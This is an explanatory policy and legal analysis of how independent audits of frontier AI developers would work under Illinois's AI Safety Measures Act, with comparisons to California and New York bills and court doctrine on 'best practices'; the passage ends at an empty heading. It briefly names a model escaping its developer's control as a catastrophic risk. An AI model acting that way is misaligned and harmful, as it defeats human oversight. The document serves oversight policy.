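# Auditing frontier AI under a "best practices" standard: legal meaning, objective criteria and common methods

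## What is an AI audit, and what does it need before it can begin?

An audit is an independent examination that uses evidence to compare something with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The most familiar kind is the financial audit. A company's managers prepare financial statements, an outside firm checks them against accounting rules, and investors who never see the ledgers rely on the firm's signed opinion.

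Legislators, researchers and some AI companies now want something comparable for artificial intelligence, though they disagree about its form. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Washington advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), describes proposals for independent audits, private bodies that certify models, government approval before release, and outsiders embedded in AI companies. Illinois has passed a law requiring the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

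Those companies build frontier models, a loose name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines them more precisely, as general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Act's audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for how such audits should work, instead defines frontier models by performance, as those within a year of the state of the art. An ageing model can therefore stop being a frontier model under this definition, but not under the Illinois one.

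A frontier AI framework is a document that describes how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Illinois law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Such an incident could occur, for example, if a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer would treat a model's capabilities as dangerous and the safeguards it would then apply.

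### The parts of an audit

Accountants have already defined what an audit consists of, and most of that definition applies easily to AI. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) set it out in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for checking things other than past financial results. An audit always involves at least three parties: whoever is responsible for the thing being examined, the auditor, and the people who will use the report. MIA's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), the Malaysian accountancy institute's edition of a companion text, lists this relationship as one of five elements, along with a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report.

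| Part | A company's accounts | A frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Party audited | The company's management | The developer |
| Auditor | An outside accounting firm | An outside body with expertise in auditing and AI safety |
| Readers who rely on the report | Investors and lenders | Regulators, customers, insurers, the public |
| Subject matter | Profits, debts and assets | Safety testing before release, for example |
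| Criteria | Accounting rules | A law, a technical standard or the developer's own framework |
| Evidence | Invoices, contracts, bank confirmations | Test logs, records of release decisions, interviews, access to the model |
| Conclusion | A signed opinion on the accounts | A signed report on whether the developer met the criteria |

An audit's readers can be inside the organisation. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, gives the example of a board that wants an independent view of operations that its managers run. An AI developer's directors could similarly commission an audit of the safety team, and they would not have to share the result outside the company.

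One row of the table obscures a distinction that IAASB makes between the underlying subject matter and the subject matter information. In an audit of accounts, a company's debts are the underlying subject matter, and the figure for debt in its balance sheet is the subject matter information, on which the auditor gives an opinion. For a frontier model, the underlying subject matter might be how far the model can help a novice grow a pathogen, and the information would be the developer's statement that the model tested below the danger threshold. A misstatement is any difference, including an omission, between that statement and the one that a correct use of the criteria would have produced.

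Either the auditor or the company can do the measuring. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company tests it and the auditor judges the quality of that work. They base their own method on verification, although they concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. They choose it partly because it is cheaper on a large scale and partly because auditors who ran the tests themselves would lack the distance to judge how rigorous those tests were. An audit can also combine the two approaches. In one of the more demanding forms that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors check the developer's documents and rerun a sample of its internal evaluations to see whether staff carried them out as described.

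### Evaluations, red teams and certificates

People who write about AI use "audit" for many things that lack some of these parts. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people often use auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on audits of AI systems, found that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. About two thirds of those audits were concepts or proposals, so the figures describe a young research literature better than they describe working auditors. Even careful writers use the term differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) keeps "audit" for technical examinations and uses "assurance" for technical and process checks together, on the ground that "audit" sounds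 punitive.

Suppose a developer has trained a new frontier model. In its framework, the developer promises that staff will test whether every such model can help with biological weapons before release, and will hold back any model that scores above a stated threshold until stronger safeguards are in place.

An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, researchers might ask a model 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions and report that it answered 62% correctly. That score is informative, but it isn't a pass or a fail until someone sets a threshold to compare it with.

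In a red-team exercise, invited testers attack a model. For example, specialists might spend two weeks trying to persuade it to give dangerous instructions that it would normally refuse to give. Bogen points out that these exercises have different aims, which call for different people. A company needs a broad group of testers who are free to choose what they try if it wants to discover harms that nobody foresaw, but it does better with experts and a fixed protocol when checking whether a particular safeguard works.

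In an audit of the same model, an independent firm would use the promise made in the framework as its criterion. It would check whether the tests happened before the release date, whether the score crossed the threshold and, if so, whether the stronger safeguards were running when customers got access. The evaluation and the red team's findings would be evidence. According to Lam and colleagues, an audit has to end in a determination that its readers can act on, whereas a risk assessment can end in an open list of concerns.

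A certification is a formal attestation, usually based on an audit, that something meets a published set of requirements. A certification body might examine the management system under which the developer built this model, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines, and issue a certificate for customers to see. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 already specifies who may audit and certify AI management systems. Such a certificate would cover how the company organises its work but not whether this model is dangerous. Some proposals that CDT describes would go further by having independent verification organisations certify the models themselves.

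### Rules for the auditor and criteria for the developer

Every audit involves two sets of rules. Auditing standards govern the auditor's work, covering competence, independence, the amount and quality of evidence to gather, and what the report must contain. Criteria are the requirements the audited party has to meet. In a financial audit, for example, an auditing standard may require the auditor to confirm a bank balance with the bank instead of relying on the managers' statements. The criteria include accounting rules, such as the rule that sets when managers may record a sale.

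The rules for conducting an audit are easy to confuse with the rules that the audited party must meet. Lam and colleagues, who model their method on financial audits, describe those audits as checking conformity with "generally accepted accounting standards (GAAS)". In American usage, GAAS stands for generally accepted *auditing* standards, and the rules for the accounts are called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The error doesn't affect their argument, but the same confusion in a statute could leave one of the two sets of rules unwritten.

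A law can specify an audit's criteria or the auditor's conduct and leave the other open. For example, a law might forbid the release of any model scoring above 50% on a named test, but not specify who runs the test or how. The criterion is exact, but a model could meet it because a friendly tester used a weak set-up. Another law might require an independent, well-qualified auditor with full access to the company to judge whether the developer's precautions are "adequate". Two honest auditors with the same evidence could then reach opposite conclusions.

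Legislators have mostly focused on auditors, and on only part of their job. Lam and colleagues found that AI audit laws and bills concentrated on independence and largely left out procedures. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), ISO/IEC 42006 has a similar gap, since it governs the impartiality of certifiers but does not address evidence. In 2021 the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU) in 2024, said the main barriers to checking compliance were the lack of accepted standards for AI systems and the lack of professional standards for what an audit should cover (RTAU, 2021).

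The best-practices clause in the Illinois law governs how auditors do their work, which must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". On its own, the clause doesn't specify how safe a model must be.

### The model, the company or its claims

An auditor of a frontier developer might examine how the model behaves, how the company runs its safety work, or whether the company's public statements are true. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it can follow its safety framework fully and still release a dangerous model because the framework's risk threshold was too high.

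Behaviour is what most people care about, and it is the hardest of these to specify. The criterion has to be stated in terms of outputs, such as a minimum refusal rate on a set of harmful requests, and the evidence comes from tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the company that made it. Auditors may examine the flagship product but not an internal version with wider permissions. Engineers may relax a filter the week after the test. The public service may be well guarded while the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take them and run the model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole.

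Because processes leave records, it is far easier to establish that a review committee met before a launch, saw the test results and signed off than to establish that a model cannot help someone poison people. The weakness of auditing processes is that a committee can meet on schedule and still approve everything without scrutiny.

When auditing claims, the auditor checks whether a company's statements are true. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, and give the example of a figure for the computing power used in training. This approach is practical while the field argues about standards, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it says it ran without settling how safe is safe enough. But the company chooses what to claim, so one that promises little has less to fail on than one that promises a great deal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify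 claims and to judge systems and practices against outside standards, and they call a meaningful set of such standards critical.

### How sure the auditor has to be

No auditor offers certainty. The accounting profession works with two levels of confidence, and a reader needs to know which one a report carries.

Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two levels. The auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states directly that the developer complied in all material respects. ("Material" refers to errors large or serious enough to affect the people relying on the report.) Limited assurance takes less work and leaves more risk, so the auditor reports only that they found nothing in the work they did to suggest a material failure.

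Suppose an auditor is checking whether a developer's published test results are accurate. For limited assurance, the auditor could consider the process that produced the results and look harder wherever an error seemed likely. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB's rules require the auditor to go further by evaluating the design of the relevant internal controls (the company's own checks against error) and confirming, by more than asking staff, that these controls exist. Even then, the auditor relies on samples and judgement, and the evidence is often persuasive rather than conclusive.

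MIA notes that an engagement to examine accounts is called an audit if it gives reasonable assurance and a review if it gives limited assurance, so an accountant who hears "audit" will expect the higher level. AI auditing has no such convention. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from a study of one system over weeks or a few months to continuous verification designed to catch active deception. They think that audits at the lower two levels could find honest mistakes but would be less likely to find fraud, and that the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

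### Before the work can start

Under IAASB's standard, an auditor must check several conditions before accepting a job. The auditor must be independent and competent, and the parties' roles must be suitable. The subject matter must be identifiable and consistently measurable. The auditor must also expect to get the evidence, intend to give a written conclusion, and believe the audit has a rational purpose. The auditor should decline the job if they expect the client's proposed restrictions to prevent them from reaching a conclusion.

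An audit also needs suitable criteria that the report's readers can access. IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors using them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. A promise to "take appropriate precautions" does not meet that requirement, and the standard explicitly rules out vague descriptions of expectations. A promise to finish a named set of tests before release is much more likely to meet it.

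How much checking the criteria need depends partly on where they come from. Auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they are set by law, or issued by a recognised expert body after an open process, unless something indicates otherwise. They may not presume this of criteria that a company wrote for the audit. A frontier AI framework is hard to classify because a law may require it, but the developer being audited chooses most of its content.

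AI safety also differs from financial accounts in what an auditor has to measure. Accounts mostly record past events in units of money, whereas a developer's judgement that a model poses no catastrophic risk is partly a forecast, and much of it is qualitative. The IAASB allows for such subjects but cautions that these traits affect how precisely they can be measured and how persuasive the evidence is. An auditor can't avoid the problem by giving only limited assurance, because a subject unfit for the higher level of assurance is also unfit for the lower one. But an auditor can report only on a part for which suitable criteria exist, such as whether the promised tests took place, and state, if necessary, that the report does not cover the rest.

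If the preconditions are missing and the client cannot or will not supply them, the auditor has to decline. IAASB makes an exception for engagements that law or regulation requires, but the auditor's report must not then claim that the work followed the international standard.

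## Where does the "best practices" wording come from, and what does the law require?

Illinois's best-practices clause closely follows the wording of two earlier bills on frontier models, one in California and one in New York. Neither bill's audit duty became law, and the Illinois version leaves out most of the rules that once accompanied the clause.

### California: a clause with a regulator behind it

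The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to retain an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have had to work in a way "consistent with best practices for auditors". That phrase would have been the only standard for the first year. By January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue binding rules for the audits. The rules had to be consistent with guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and AI Safety Institute, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve them.

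SB 1047 also prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report, and auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated the audit provisions or the agency's rules could be liable for a civil penalty. But the bill's cross-references were carelessly drafted. The requirement that auditors follow the agency's rules cites the subdivision on computing thresholds instead of the one on audits, and a penalty apparently meant for misrepresentation cites the paragraph on publishing the report.

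The bill would also have required each developer to write a safety protocol that stated its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. Developers would have had to record their tests fully enough for others to repeat them. Auditors would therefore have had a document to check developers against, as well as rules for the audit itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), a bulletin on state AI legislation.

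### New York: the clause on its own

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2025. Its audit provisions closely followed SB 1047's, requiring an annual audit, a report on any "instances of noncompliance", an assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. But the bill shortened the standard for the auditor's work to "consistent with best practices", dropping "for auditors". It set no penalties specific to auditors and assigned no agency to write audit rules. The developer's safety protocol still had to be detailed enough for a third party to check, but the bill omitted the words "in an objective manner".

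Legislators removed the audit duty before they passed the bill. Open States' *S 6953* dates the final version, print B, to 9 June 2025 and its passage through both houses to 12 June. The New York State Senate's text of print B omits both the audit duty and the earlier requirement that a third party be able to check the protocol. MultiState reported that month that the audit requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness.

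Law firms have told this history differently. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to amendments made in 2026, after the governor had signed the Act. That cannot be right, because the replacement bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, identifies print B as the text it repeals. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* mistakes an earlier version, print A, for the signed law and lists audit obligations among its contents. If that description of print A is accurate, the audit duty remained in the bill until 9 June.

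California had meanwhile passed a narrower frontier AI law, SB 53. A state working group on AI policy recommended third-party audits. But neither California nor New York ended up requiring them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Illinois: two drafts in eight days

SB 315 had been in the Illinois Senate since January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH". On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's text with a frontier AI law. The amendment's audit provisions repeat those of the original RAISE bill almost word for word, including the phrase "consistent with best practices".

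On 19 May she filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with a much longer audit subsection that was enacted unchanged. This version added "generally accepted auditing standards" to the clause.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | RAISE Act as introduced (New York, 2025) | SB 315, draft of 11 May 2026 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the auditor's work | Best practices for auditors, plus state rules | Best practices | Best practices | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
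| Auditor's competence | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Demonstrated competence, including experience of hiring frontier safety experts |
| Financial independence | Left to state rules | Not specified | Not specified | No financial interest either way; pay cannot depend on results |
| Failures the report must cover | Any the auditor identifies | Any the auditor identifies | Any the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
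| State access to the report | Unredacted, on request | Unredacted, on request | On request, with only the redactions federal law requires | Redacted |
| Penalties aimed at auditors | Yes | No | No | No |
| Start of audits | 2026 | When the law took effect | 2027 | 2028 |

The bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists Edly-Allen as the filer of all four Senate amendments but does not record who asked for the new audit language. The changes are poor evidence of who did, because they favour different sides. The rules on competence and payment make the audit more credible, while the later start, the security limits on auditors and the wider redactions make it more acceptable to developers.

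The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Capitol News Illinois reported that at the signing he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and singles out the annual audit as the significant step beyond those states' laws.

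### What the auditor examines, and when

Section 10(d) of the Act requires a yearly audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10. That section contains most of a large developer's continuing duties:

- to publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, review it at least once a year, and explain any material change within 30 days;
- to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments;
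- to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
- to avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The auditor does not have to check compliance with other parts of the Act, such as section 15, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and section 20, which protects whistleblowers. An auditor would see how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must describe that process, but a late report to the state would breach section 15 rather than section 10.

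The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began work that month would have almost no record of compliance with the framework to examine. The Act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not specify the period the report must cover.

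### Who may audit, and what they may see

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" to perform the audit, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Read literally, the provision requires past experience hiring such people but does not require them to work on the audit.

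Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment, or its amount, to the results. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would. Section 10(d) does not require a developer to change auditors after a number of years.

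The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. "Materials" plainly covers documents, but the subsection does not mention staff interviews or direct access to a model. An auditor who wanted to rerun a test would therefore have to argue that the model is itself a necessary material.

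The developer may also impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, sign confidentiality terms, and accept restrictions on taking notes or on copying, keeping and removing materials. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since stolen bioweapons test results could do real harm. But an auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to show later what a conclusion was based on, and the Act does not expressly require the restrictions to leave the auditor able to do the job. The auditor's best argument against such restrictions is the right of access, because the Act requires the developer to give access but only provides that it "may" impose protocols.

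### What goes into the report

The auditor's central task is to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor must describe them, explain each one and its rationale, and give any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has made senior people responsible for implementation and given them real authority.

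The report must also include information that helps readers judge the audit itself: the personnel involved, how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, any conflicts those people have, the methodology, and the nature of the information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign to certify the results. The 11 May draft required this signature but none of the other information. These disclosures matter more than usual here because the law leaves the method open, so a published account of the method is the main way for outsiders to learn what "best practices" meant to a particular auditor.

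The Act does not specify whether the auditor must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Two auditors could therefore both sign reports finding substantial compliance after doing very different amounts of work, and a reader would have to infer the difference from the methodology.

### "Substantially complied" and "material deviations"

The Act defines neither phrase. In ordinary legal usage, substantially complying with a requirement means meeting its essentials despite minor failures. "Material" presumably has the same meaning as in other audits.

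Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run 30 safety tests before every release but runs only 29. Few auditors would call the omission material if the missing test merely duplicated another, but most would if it was the only test of whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. Cases between these are harder to judge. For example, the developer might run all 30 tests but finish two a week after release, with reassuring results. One auditor could treat this as a scheduling error, and another as a failure of the one safeguard that was supposed to work before the public got access.

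The 11 May draft left less to the auditor's judgement, because it required the report to include any instance of noncompliance that the auditor identified. Under the enacted wording, an auditor may leave out deviations that seem immaterial. This can keep minor lapses, such as a late web page, out of the report, but it also means that what the public learns depends on the auditor's threshold. The Act does not require the auditor to disclose that threshold separately from the methodology.

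The same threshold does not bind the Attorney General. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable to a civil penalty, and the penalty section does not contain the word "substantially". The amount depends on the severity of the violation. A developer could therefore receive a favourable audit report and still face a claim over a smaller lapse, and the Act does not make the report a defence.

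### Redaction and publication

Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to post a redacted copy on its website, along with a high-level summary of what the auditor found. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which the Act calls "the Agency".

The developer, not the auditor, redacts the report. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

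Illinois officials may get little more than the public does. The Illinois Act gives them access to the report on request "with redactions", which adds little to the copy they already receive. Under the original RAISE bill, New York's Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted report. The Illinois Act also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them. Legislators evidently expected that it might, but section 10(d) gives the state no right to demand them.

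### Best practices for whom?

"Best practices" appears in three places in section 10, and each time it applies to something different.

| Provision | What "best practices" applies to | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(a)(1) | The developer's framework | "industry-consensus best practices", alongside national and international standards | The developer must describe how it approaches incorporating them |
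| 10(c)(5) | The developer's transparency reports | "industry best practices" | Encouraged but not required |
| 10(d) | The auditor's conduct | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Mandatory |

Only the provision on auditors requires anyone to work consistently with best practices. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" incorporating them into its framework, and a short account of which standards it considered and why it rejected some might be enough. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had complied with this requirement without finding that its safety work was good by the industry's standards.

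An industry document on how to test models for biological risks, for example, might supply criteria for judging the developer, but it is not a standard for the auditor's own work. The two are easy to confuse because the wording overlaps. The California bill made clear whose practices it meant by adding "for auditors". How a court would read the Illinois phrase is a separate question.

### No rule-writer, and no penalty for a bad auditor

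SB 1047 would have required a state agency to turn "best practices" into binding audit rules, but the Illinois Act gives no agency that task. The Agency sets up channels for reporting incidents, prescribes the form of a yearly disclosure statement, collects fees and maintains a list of large developers. From 2029 it must also publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act. None of these provisions expressly authorises the Agency or the Attorney General to issue rules or guidance on how auditors should work.

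Audit rules could still come from the federal government. Section 17 requires the Agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that impose substantially equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent third-party audits, and a developer may then choose to comply with those instead. Under the 11 May draft, a federal regime could have qualified without requiring audits. New York did the opposite of Illinois. Its law created an office with rulemaking authority but did not mandate audits, according to the essay *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*.

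If an Illinois audit is inadequate, the developer pays any penalty under the Act. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The original RAISE bill tied its maximum penalty to the cost of the computing power used in training, which would have allowed at least $5 million for a first violation by any developer it covered.

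The violations include failing to have a third party perform an audit "as required by subsection (d)". Because that subsection contains the best-practices clause, the Attorney General could argue that a careless audit does not count as the required audit. If that argument succeeded, the developer would face a penalty for its auditor's poor work. This risk gives developers some reason to hire a good auditor. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor, even one who knowingly signs a false report. It leaves other laws in place, so a client might still, for example, sue its auditor for breach of contract.

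### What the audit leaves out

Section 10(d) does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe to release. In the California bill and the original New York bill, the audited section banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, so an auditor would have had to reach some view on that risk. Illinois also requires an audit, but section 10 has no such ban, so the auditor checks a narrower set of duties. The developer defines the most important of these in its own framework.

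The essay on the RAISE Act compares this kind of auditing to a detective who checks only that a suspect's alibi is internally consistent. The comparison is a little unfair to the Illinois audit, because the auditor also checks whether the developer followed its framework. But the Illinois Act gives the auditor no power to lower a danger threshold that the framework sets too high.

The ban on misleading statements comes closest to the question of safety. If a developer announces that its new model poses little catastrophic risk, an auditor checking compliance with section 10 has to consider whether that statement was materially false, and may need to examine the test results behind it closely. But the Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an auditor could conclude that a developer was wrong about its model's dangers and still report no violation.

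## How would a court or attorney general decide what "best practices" are?

The Illinois Act doesn't define "best practices", so a judge may be the first official to say what the phrase means. The question would probably reach court in a case where the Attorney General seeks a penalty from a developer because its auditor's work was too careless to count as the required audit. The judge would have to decide what the auditor should have done.

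Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add stronger safeguards to any model that scores above 50%. In 2028 its auditor reads the logs of these tests, which record a score of 34% for the latest model. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the tests before release and that the responsible committee saw the results. Without rerunning any tests, it reports that the developer has substantially complied. Months later an engineer notices that the testing software cut off the model's longer answers and marked them wrong. The correct score is 61%, so the developer released the model without safeguards it had promised.

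A court or attorney general deciding whether an audit was "consistent with best practices" could take the phrase to mean what most auditors do, what a competent professional would do, the best method experts know of, or the contents of a recognised document.

### What most auditors do

The legal scholar David Zaring traced the spread of the phrase through American federal regulation in *Best Practices* (2006). He counted 300 appearances in the 2004 Federal Register, the government's journal of rules and notices, against three in 1980. Typically, the law sets a loosely worded requirement and the regulated organisations devise their own ways to meet it. Officials then publicise some of these as "best", and other organisations copy them. Zaring concluded that this technique produces common practices rather than ideal ones, partly because people who copy each other may stop using their own knowledge.

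Zaring recommends the technique for cases where having one standard matters more than what the standard contains. That applies to some of an AI auditor's work, such as choosing report headings, where almost any shared set would make reports easier to compare. It doesn't apply to deciding whether to trust a developer's logs, because if all auditors routinely trusted them, they would all miss errors in them. Zaring was also writing mostly about practices that organisations could formally decline to adopt, whereas the Illinois clause is mandatory. His article is therefore better evidence of what the phrase tends to produce than of how a judge must read it.

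A judge who equated best practices with common practice would have few audits to compare in 2028. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported that only a handful of models exceeded the Act's computing threshold in July 2026. Analysts expected about 30 by 2027, but one developer may have several. If there were five audits in the first year and four of the auditors accepted logs without rerunning anything, their limited checking would set the standard, and the auditor in the example would have met it.

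American courts have long resisted that result in negligence cases. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court decision, concerned two tugs that each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing a weather bureau forecast by radio, but the radios on these two tugs weren't working. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had broken no custom. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". Later courts have often treated custom as evidence of reasonable care rather than proof of it. In 2013 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle a negligence case.

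Since some tugs had radios and others didn't, Hand also thought the court could simply say that the careful owners were right and the others too slack. This point may matter more in 2028, when auditors will probably be divided. If even one or two auditors rerun a sample of tests, the Attorney General can cite them in the same way. But Hand also relied on suitable radios being cheap and reasonably reliable. Rerunning a few hundred test questions would probably be cheap compared with the rest of an audit, but the auditor would need access to the model, which section 10(d) does not clearly grant.

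### What a competent professional would do

Courts give custom more weight when the defendant belongs to a profession. In *Quintana v. United Blood Services* (1991), a case about infected blood, a Colorado appeals court explained that doctors are held to the accepted practice of similarly trained doctors, not to a standard of reasonableness set by judges and juries. The state's Supreme Court then limited that deference. According to Casebriefs' *United Blood Services, Division of Blood Systems, Inc. v. Quintana*, it agreed that a professional standard applied to the blood bank but ordered a new trial because the trial court had effectively prevented the patient and her husband from proving that the whole blood-banking community's standard was unreasonably low.

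The Illinois Supreme Court dealt with a similar question about a statute's wording in *Advincula v. United Blood Services* (Freeman, 1996). It had to decide whether the state's Blood Shield Act holds a non-profit blood bank to ordinary negligence or to a professional standard of care, and it adopted the professional standard, according to CaseMine's *Professional Standard of Care Established Under the Blood Shield Act*. The Blood Shield Act refers to professional standards more plainly than the AI Act does, so the case is only a rough guide.

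Accountancy is a closer comparison than medicine. Courts generally measure an accountant accused of malpractice against the skill and care of a competent accountant, and they give great weight to the profession's written standards, though these are not always decisive. In *United States v. Simon*, a 1969 criminal fraud case about misleading accounts, eight expert accountants testified that the defendants had done nothing inconsistent with generally accepted principles and standards. The appeals court upheld the convictions, explaining that such testimony can be highly persuasive without being conclusive. A court might defer more to the profession in an ordinary dispute over a careless audit than in a fraud prosecution.

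The sentence containing the best-practices clause also requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which suggests that legislators had a competent professional in mind. A judge would still have to decide which profession. Given the developer's logs, a financial auditor might first ask what controls the company had for catching faulty test software, while an AI evaluator might start by reading the model's answers. The Act seems to require both kinds of skill.

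A trial would probably depend heavily on expert witnesses. According to the Illinois Courts' notes on jury instructions, a patient who sues a doctor for professional negligence in Illinois needs expert testimony except in limited circumstances, and the practice of judging professionals by local standards has largely faded. If a court treated AI auditors similarly, an auditor couldn't defend a weak method by showing that other firms in Chicago used it.

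The faulty logs alone would not prove that the audit was bad, because a careful auditor can miss a well-hidden error. But this error wasn't well hidden, since an auditor who opened 20 of the model's longer answers would have seen that many of them stopped mid-sentence. The Attorney General's expert would only have to say that every competent auditor reads some of the raw results, not that every competent auditor reruns tests.

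### The best method that experts know of

"Best" is literally a superlative, and European law has turned a similar superlative into a workable standard. The EU's 2010 Industrial Emissions Directive requires large plants such as refineries and cement works to use "best available techniques". "Best" means the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" limits this to techniques the industry could adopt under economically and technically viable conditions.

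The Directive also sets out how to specify the "best available techniques" for each industry. Officials, companies and environmental groups exchange data on what existing plants achieve, and the European Commission's staff compile it into a reference document. The Commission then adopts the document's main conclusions as a legal decision, including the ranges of emissions that a plant using these techniques should achieve. National authorities must normally keep a plant's permit limits within those ranges. An official writing a permit for a cement kiln can therefore look up the relevant range instead of having to decide what "best" means.

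The Illinois clause does not include the word "available" or designate a body to write reference documents. A court could still limit the requirement to feasible methods, since legislators can hardly have meant to require the impossible. But the judge would then have to weigh competing expert opinions to decide which feasible methods are best.

Another part of section 10 counts against the literal meaning. The Illinois General Assembly encouraged developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". Nothing can be superior to the best, so the phrase there must mean a good standard that a company can exceed. Courts usually presume that a phrase has the same meaning throughout a statute, although "industry best practices" for disclosure is not quite the same phrase as "best practices" for auditing.

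The auditor in the example fails under the literal reading. An independent team that reran the tests with its own software would probably have found the fault, so accepting the logs was not the best method. But nearly every other auditor would fail too, because someone can always propose more questions, better prompts or longer access. Developers would then owe penalties for audits that were sound by any ordinary measure, so a judge would be reluctant to adopt this reading.

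### What a recognised document requires

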